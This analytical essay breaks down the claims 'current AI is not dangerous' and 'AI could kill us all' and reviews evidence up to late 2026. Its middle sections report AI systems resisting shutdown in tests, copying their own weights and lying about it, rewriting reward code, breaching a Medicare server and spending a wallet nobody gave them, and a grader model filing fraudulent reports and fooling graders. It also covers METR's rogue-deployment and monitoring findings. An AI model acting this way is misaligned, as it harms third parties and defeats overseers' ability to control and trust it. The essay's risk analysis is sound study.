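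METR (2026) reviewed the same report and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is useful evidence about frequent, noticeable failures, but weaker evidence about rare failures or deliberate concealment.

Another advantage of a narrow claim is that a reviewer can accept it and still reject the evidence for it, as METR did with Anthropic's claim about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the lack of detail in the possible answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because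 later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do research and development in key domains.

METR also noticed that the claim leaves out a model that might greatly speed up AI research before it could automate the research completely, though such a model could be dangerous too. The threat description in Anthropic's September system card covers models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams.

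Of the threats in the card's main catastrophe assessments, that one comes closest to structural danger, because Anthropic lists rapid disruption to the global balance of power among its possible results. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own progress and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. But a slow change would not cross this threshold either. The other assessments concern misaligned systems and chemical or biological weapons, not an economy that gradually stops needing people, so the card should not be read as a general assurance about society.

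Leaving out gradual disempowerment is understandable, because one company cannot easily test what will happen when thousands of organisations adopt AI from several developers. But combining the safety cases for individual systems doesn't cover this risk, since people can lose influence even if each company's software is safe by itself.

thezvi is more critical of two other omissions in Anthropic's August report. Cyberattacks are not among its core threats, which thezvi finds odd even if they might not be catastrophic by themselves. The section on misalignment also concentrates on models that intend harm, and thezvi argues that much of the damage in OpenAI's tests was incidental. These are good objections to the choice of threats, and they are easy to make because Anthropic stated which threats it had chosen.

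### "Current AI is not dangerous"

Someone who says "AI is not dangerous" might mean any or all of four claims. Below is one way to state each in full. The numbers are illustrative, and whether the claims are true is a separate question.

- **No takeover.** By the end of 2027, no AI system that a company had built by 5 December 2026, whether released or internal, will gain control over humanity's future by pursuing its own aims. The probability that one does is below 1 in 10,000, compared with zero if the systems did not exist. This holds for every current use, even if the developer's monitoring fails.
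- **No unwanted harmful actions by agents.** During 2027, agents that companies had released by 5 December 2026 will do software work for businesses. Per hour of work, they will be no more likely than human contractors to kill someone or cause over $1 million of damage through actions that neither the developer nor the user wanted. This assumes that businesses keep the developer's permission checks and monitoring switched on.
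- **No catastrophic misuse.** During 2027, public access to the models that companies had released by 5 December 2026 will add less than 0.1 percentage points to the probability that somebody deliberately kills more than 10,000 people. The baseline is a world where attackers have only search engines and textbooks. This assumes that closed models keep their present filters and that attackers can remove any safeguards on open ones.
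- **No structural catastrophe.** By the end of 2046, the spread of AI no more capable than today's through companies, governments and armed forces will cause neither a nuclear war nor a permanent loss of human influence over the economy and the state. The probability is below 1% higher than if AI had stayed as it was in 2020. This assumes the laws and treaties of December 2026, and applies even if every system does what its user wants and no user wants a catastrophe.

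The last claim needs a longer period because institutions change slowly. Limiting it to 2027 would make it much easier to defend but much less interesting. The claim about agents compares them with human contractors because even careful people sometimes cause damage at work. A speaker who means that agents will never cause serious damage should say so, though that claim is far harder to defend.

Stating the claims in full also shows what they omit. The claim about misuse covers public access to released models, so someone worried about coups would need a separate claim about a company using an internal model to seize power. All four claims are about AI no more capable than today's, so they can't show that next year's models will need no new laws, although people often say "current AI is not dangerous" in arguments about such laws.

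A listener with time for only one question should ask, "What harm are you ruling out, and who or what would cause it?" If the answer is that machines won't take over, the speaker has made only the first claim. The listener can then ask for separate reasons to believe the others.

### "AI could kill us all"

The word "could" is a problem here because it fits a probability of one in a billion as well as one in three. "AI" doesn't specify whether the systems exist yet, or whether they would act on their own aims. The phrase "kill us all" is clearer, but it excludes a takeover that leaves people alive and a nuclear war that some people survive. Precise versions of the warning might be:

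- **A takeover that ends in extinction.** Suppose that by 2040 companies build AI systems that outperform the best human experts at almost all intellectual work, and give them access to laboratories, factories and weapons. If methods for aligning and monitoring the systems are no better than those of December 2026, there is at least a 5% chance that the systems will kill everyone by 2100 while pursuing aims that nobody wanted. Without such systems, the chance of extinction from this cause would be zero.
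- **Misuse that ends in extinction.** Between 2027 and 2050, there is at least a 1% chance that a group will use AI to design and release pathogens that kill everyone. If AI had stopped improving in 2022, the chance of such an attack would be below 0.1%. This assumes that anyone can download highly capable models and that no law makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.
- **A structural process that ends in extinction.** By 2150, there is at least a 1% chance that competition between automated companies will use up the farmland and water that people need to survive, though each company's AI does what its owners ask and no owner wants this result. The chance would be close to zero if people still ran the companies. This assumes that environmental and competition laws remain as they were in December 2026.

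These claims require different evidence. Tests of whether models hide their aims are relevant to the first, and tests of whether models can help a novice in a laboratory to the second. Neither provides much evidence about competition between automated companies. Experts who give a single probability of extinction from AI may be adding together estimates of very different quality.

A speaker who fears a takeover that leaves people alive should change the harm in the first claim from "kill everyone" to "gain permanent control over humanity's future". This change cannot lower the probability, because systems that killed everyone would also have gained that control.

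Stating the claims precisely also shows that the two original sentences need not conflict. Someone can consistently believe that no present system will take over by the end of 2027 and that much more capable systems have a 5% chance of killing everyone by 2100. Two people who share both beliefs might still argue if one says "current AI is not dangerous" and the other answers "AI could kill us all".

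When someone warns that AI could kill us, a listener can ask, "What would kill us, and how likely do you think it is?" If the answer is a terrorist with a pathogen, the warning is about misuse. If the speaker names a cause but won't give even a rough probability range, the listener knows only that the speaker considers it possible.

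## What the evidence says about current AI, claim by claim

"Current AI is not dangerous" can stand for four claims. The evidence up to December 2026 supports one of them, that current AI will not take over, much better than the other three. AI agents have repeatedly done harmful things that nobody wanted. For misuse and structural danger, researchers have measured many small harms but know little about whether these could grow into a catastrophe.

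### No takeover by current systems

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., October 2026) is the first structured review of the quality of this evidence. The researchers rated 19 studies of whether AI systems have properties that would help them escape their developers' control. They took eight such properties from published accounts of how this might happen. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured its property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

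Some studies tested more than one property, so there were 25 ratings. Twenty of them suggested that AI had the property. The last column shows how the verdict would have changed if the raters had been stricter or more lenient.

| Property | Results for | Results against | Verdict | Stricter / more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (making and carrying out plans independently) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / highly plausible |
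| Autonomous replication (making copies of itself and keeping them running) | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that looks right during training) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how it is scored) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
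| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when people are testing it) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible / weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible / highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade of the evidence, not a probability. A study can report alarming behaviour and still be weak evidence. One team put 16 models in crises where a harmful act was the only way to keep pursuing their goal. Models did resist shutdown, but they had few alternatives, and some reasoned about the good of the organisation rather than their own survival. In an Apollo Research test described by Fortune (2026), Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed were its own weights (the numbers that make up a model) to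 another server, then lied about it. But the researchers had strongly instructed the models to pursue a goal.

Other results are harder to attribute to the way the experiment was set up. Models that had learned to exploit easy flaws in their training tasks went on to rewrite the code that calculated their reward, without being trained to. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it.

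Replication is probably the property most relevant to a takeover, since a system that runs only on its developer's computers is easy to stop. The two studies of replication reached different conclusions, but neither showed a model sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles, such as obtaining resources and avoiding detection.

The review gives the first claim only limited support. No study scored high on how well its result would hold in the real world, and Uuk and colleagues think a high score may be unachievable for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers can't let a model try to escape for real. The evidence could therefore stay weak even if the danger grew. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and its verdict on situational awareness already looks doubtful, given that OpenAI's agents spent part of July 2026 working out how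 to fool a grader. However, the sample probably leans towards alarming results, because the team chose studies partly for their influence, and studies that find nothing alarming attract less attention.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides more direct evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they monitored their agents. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

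This is good evidence for the first claim, because agents that can't survive discovery can't take over the world. But METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and nearly nine months have passed since its assessment ended on 16 March. The companies also had a lot of influence over the process. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies do. That is a reason for stricter rules next time, but it doesn't show that the main conclusion is wrong.

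None of this evidence can justify a probability as low as 1 in 10,000, the figure used to illustrate the claim in the previous section. The tests show what particular systems could do in particular conditions, and someone still has to judge how likely the tests are to have missed something.

### No unwanted harmful actions by agents

The second claim is false if it means that agents never do harm that nobody asked for. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a voluntary reporting scheme in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and published six reports of misbehaving models. A month later, its disclosure page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The cases dated from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose those until months later.

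Forlini describes several of the cases:

- A "highly persistent" internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. It questioned several times whether this was ethical, then went ahead.
- A model found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.
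- A model looking up public data got into internal systems and changed them.
- A model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

OpenAI marked the first and third of these as critical. The last is troubling for a different reason. Developers rely on automated graders to catch bad behaviour in training, but in the hospital case the grader approved some of the model's answers and rejected others without consistently flagging how the model had obtained them. A grader like this can reward cheating, as happened in the training that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

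The breach of an Australian government website shows how slowly such an incident can come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could send the server instructions through the public reporting page and have them carried out, and it retrieved both public and non-public data.

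OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past runs. The company emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor. His government now plans a dedicated AI regulator that can enforce large penalties.

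These incidents are a long way from takeover. Uuk and colleagues cite Stix and colleagues' scale for loss of control. It runs from "deviation", where the harm is small and easy to interrupt, through "bounded" loss of control, where the harm is severe but people can still interrupt it, to "strict" loss of control, where the harm is severe and very hard to interrupt. The Medicare breach was a deviation. To move much further up the scale, the agent would have needed to keep its access, find computers of its own to run on, and resist people trying to stop it. The agent that spent someone else's cryptocurrency did acquire a resource, but it used the money to finish its task.

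The agents also don't seem to have had a secret plan. In July, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune that the Hugging Face attack showed no sign of an attempt to mislead users or of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. The later investigation found agents trying to fool a grader, so there was some deception. But they did it to pass the test OpenAI had set them, so he still seems right about scheming.

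METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a wider collection, supports the same assessment. It lists 44 cases, collected mainly for METR's spring report, in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. METR considers keeping a rogue deployment going against a high-priority effort to shut it down well beyond the agents' observed abilities.

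METR adds that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 "if applied", but at OpenAI nobody looked for two months, so an agent didn't need to be good at hiding to go unnoticed. OpenAI told Forlini's readers that it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of that traffic. These sensible changes reduce the opportunity for this kind of incident, but they don't remove the models' tendency to behave this way.

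The more precise version of the second claim, which compares released agents with human contractors, is still open. The Medicare agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, so its behaviour doesn't refute that claim. The METR collection is somewhat more relevant, since METR believes most of the 24 cases it took from public documents happened in real use. But 21 of the 24 come from Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes.

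The available evidence doesn't show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, so its 19 cases amount to less than one per 100 million runs. That figure isn't a reliable rate of misbehavior, because the 19 are only the cases OpenAI has found and described, one case can involve hundreds of agents, and many runs may never give an agent the chance to break into anything. A fair comparison with human contractors would also need the same figure for them and a rule about which harms and expenses to count. The Medicare breach did little damage, but it led to a government taskforce and a review by several agencies, which may have been expensive.

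### No catastrophic misuse

The third claim is that current models add less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a deliberate attack in 2027 that kills more than 10,000 people. No terrorist attack has ever killed that many, but this is weak evidence for the claim. Even if AI added 5 percentage points a year, 50 times the claimed limit, 95% of years would pass without an attack that AI had made possible. We can't tell from a few years without such an attack whether the risk is negligible or alarming, so the case for the claim has to rest on what the models can do and how well their safeguards work.

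The evidence on computer attacks has changed quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attackers were already using AI, and in December 2025 OpenAI warned that its upcoming models could pose high cybersecurity risks. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classified this warning as a hazard, not an incident, because no direct harm had yet occurred. Within eight months of the warning, OpenAI's own agents had broken into other organisations' servers. Someone with a similar model and no safeguards could do the same deliberately.

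Defenders can use the same ability. In October 2026, security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and Information Age reports that several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs. Australia's minister for cybersecurity, Tony Burke, wants the government to use such tools to find weaknesses "before others do". It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Even a very costly cyberattack might not kill anyone.

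Biological and chemical weapons are a more plausible route to 10,000 deaths. The most important evidence here is that Anthropic bases its low estimate of the risk from Mythos 5.1 on filters and security. At least one developer, then, no longer relies on the argument that its best model is too weak to help someone make such weapons. The claim now depends much more on these kinds of safeguards and on the practical difficulties of laboratory work that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

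An experiment on a much milder kind of misuse shows how much safeguards can matter. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that was told to argue either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after talking to one that promoted the theory. Telling the model to give only accurate information made the promotion far less effective, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to take part. Later corrections also reversed the effect of the promotion. These results are encouraging where companies want to prevent such misuse, but people who run their own models can leave out the accuracy instruction.

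Political fakes are already common. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examines a dataset of 112 entries, of which 71 had political themes. In 58, the content misrepresented prominent politicians, most often by imitating them in video or audio to announce invented policies or describe events that never happened. These fakes harm the people imitated and anyone deceived. However, the dataset doesn't measure whether they changed anyone's mind, and researchers dispute the effect of misinformation on political attitudes more fiercely than any other part of the subject. The dataset also provides no evidence about an attack that kills thousands. If fakes like these contribute to a catastrophe, they will more likely do so through the gradual loss of trust that Kasirzadeh describes, which belongs under the fourth claim.

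### No structural catastrophe

Researchers can't yet test a forecast that runs to 2046, but they can look for early signs that people are losing influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such signs in 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Anthropic's Claude (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and a third, Raymond Douglas, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

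The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. Losing a skill, such as steering by the stars after coming to rely on satellite navigation, doesn't count by itself. An AI model rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user in one of these three ways, so that the researchers did not need to read private messages.

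Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which can make disempowerment more likely. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote dozens of romantic messages for a user to send, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them.

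A small rate can still mean many people. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, one in 2,000 would be 50,000 a day. But this rate counts conversations with the potential for harm, and the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. They did find a few cases of regret, including people who had sent messages Claude wrote and later felt that "it wasn't me".

Two further results look worse. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common in conversations on which users had left feedback, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Different kinds of people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models on users' immediate approval may encourage the problem.

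Sharma and colleagues suggest one way this could bear on the fourth claim. Teams of people and AI may displace people working alone, and if the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, important work could drift away from human values. That is plausible, but their study didn't test it. The study also measures something different from the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Someone can lose their job to a chatbot without ever asking one for advice, or have Claude write all their love letters and still keep their union membership and their vote.

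Political persuasion is a more direct threat to democracy, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the humans chose their issues and could win £1,000 bonuses. It also raised nearly three times as much real money for a charity as professional fundraisers did. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

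Those experiments put people into a conversation with a persuader, whereas people can ignore one in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

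Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. In standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36, which makes the open conversation about 11 times as effective rather than 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

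Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, had reached a similar view a week earlier. He argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use persuasive AI, yet there is no evidence of it working outside studies. Covert campaigns are hard to detect, which weakens this argument a little. The experiment is stronger evidence, though it tested a single policy over eight weeks. Even a shift of 1 point might decide a close election if one company's assistant pushed most of a country in the same direction, which is close to what Yann LeCun fears. But one bad election would fall far short of a permanent loss of human influence.

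The falling share of American income that goes to workers is the evidence closest to what Kulveit and colleagues proposed to measure. We would expect this share to fall if companies needed people less. But it was also falling in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed that fall on foreign competition, weaker unions and the market power of large firms, which could also explain a recent fall.

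AI could also lower workers' share of national income without replacing anybody. Suppose a country earns 100 and its workers receive 52. A boom in data centres raises the total to 110, and all the extra income goes to the owners of chip companies. The workers' share drops from 52% to about 47%, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. To attribute a fall to replacement, researchers would need to show that it was largest in the industries and occupations that had handed the most work to AI, and that those industries were not already declining faster than others.

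Even if AI had clearly caused a fall in workers' share of income, the fall would be more direct evidence of inequality than of disempowerment. The argument for disempowerment also requires that people who earn a smaller share lose the power to change the rules, which the national accounts don't measure. The fourth claim also rules out a nuclear war caused by structural effects of AI. Studies of chatbots and wages are irrelevant to that danger, and much of the relevant evidence, such as how well AI can track submarines, is likely to be secret.

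The table gives a verdict on each claim and an observation that would change it.

| Claim | How well the evidence supports it | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No takeover by current systems | Well for the systems METR examined in early 2026, less well for newer ones, and not to a figure as low as 1 in 10,000 | Outside evaluators find that agents could keep running while their developer is trying hard to stop them |
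| No unwanted harmful actions by agents | False if it means that such actions never happen; untested as a comparison with human contractors | Companies publish rates of serious incidents per hour of work for released agents and for contractors |
| No catastrophic misuse | Weakly, and only while safeguards on the most capable models hold | An open model gives novices the help that Anthropic now filters out, or careful trials show that such help makes little difference |
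| No structural catastrophe | Hardly tested; the measured harms are mostly small or hard to attribute to AI | Workers' income and bargaining power fall fastest where AI has replaced the most people, and institutions there can't take the work back |
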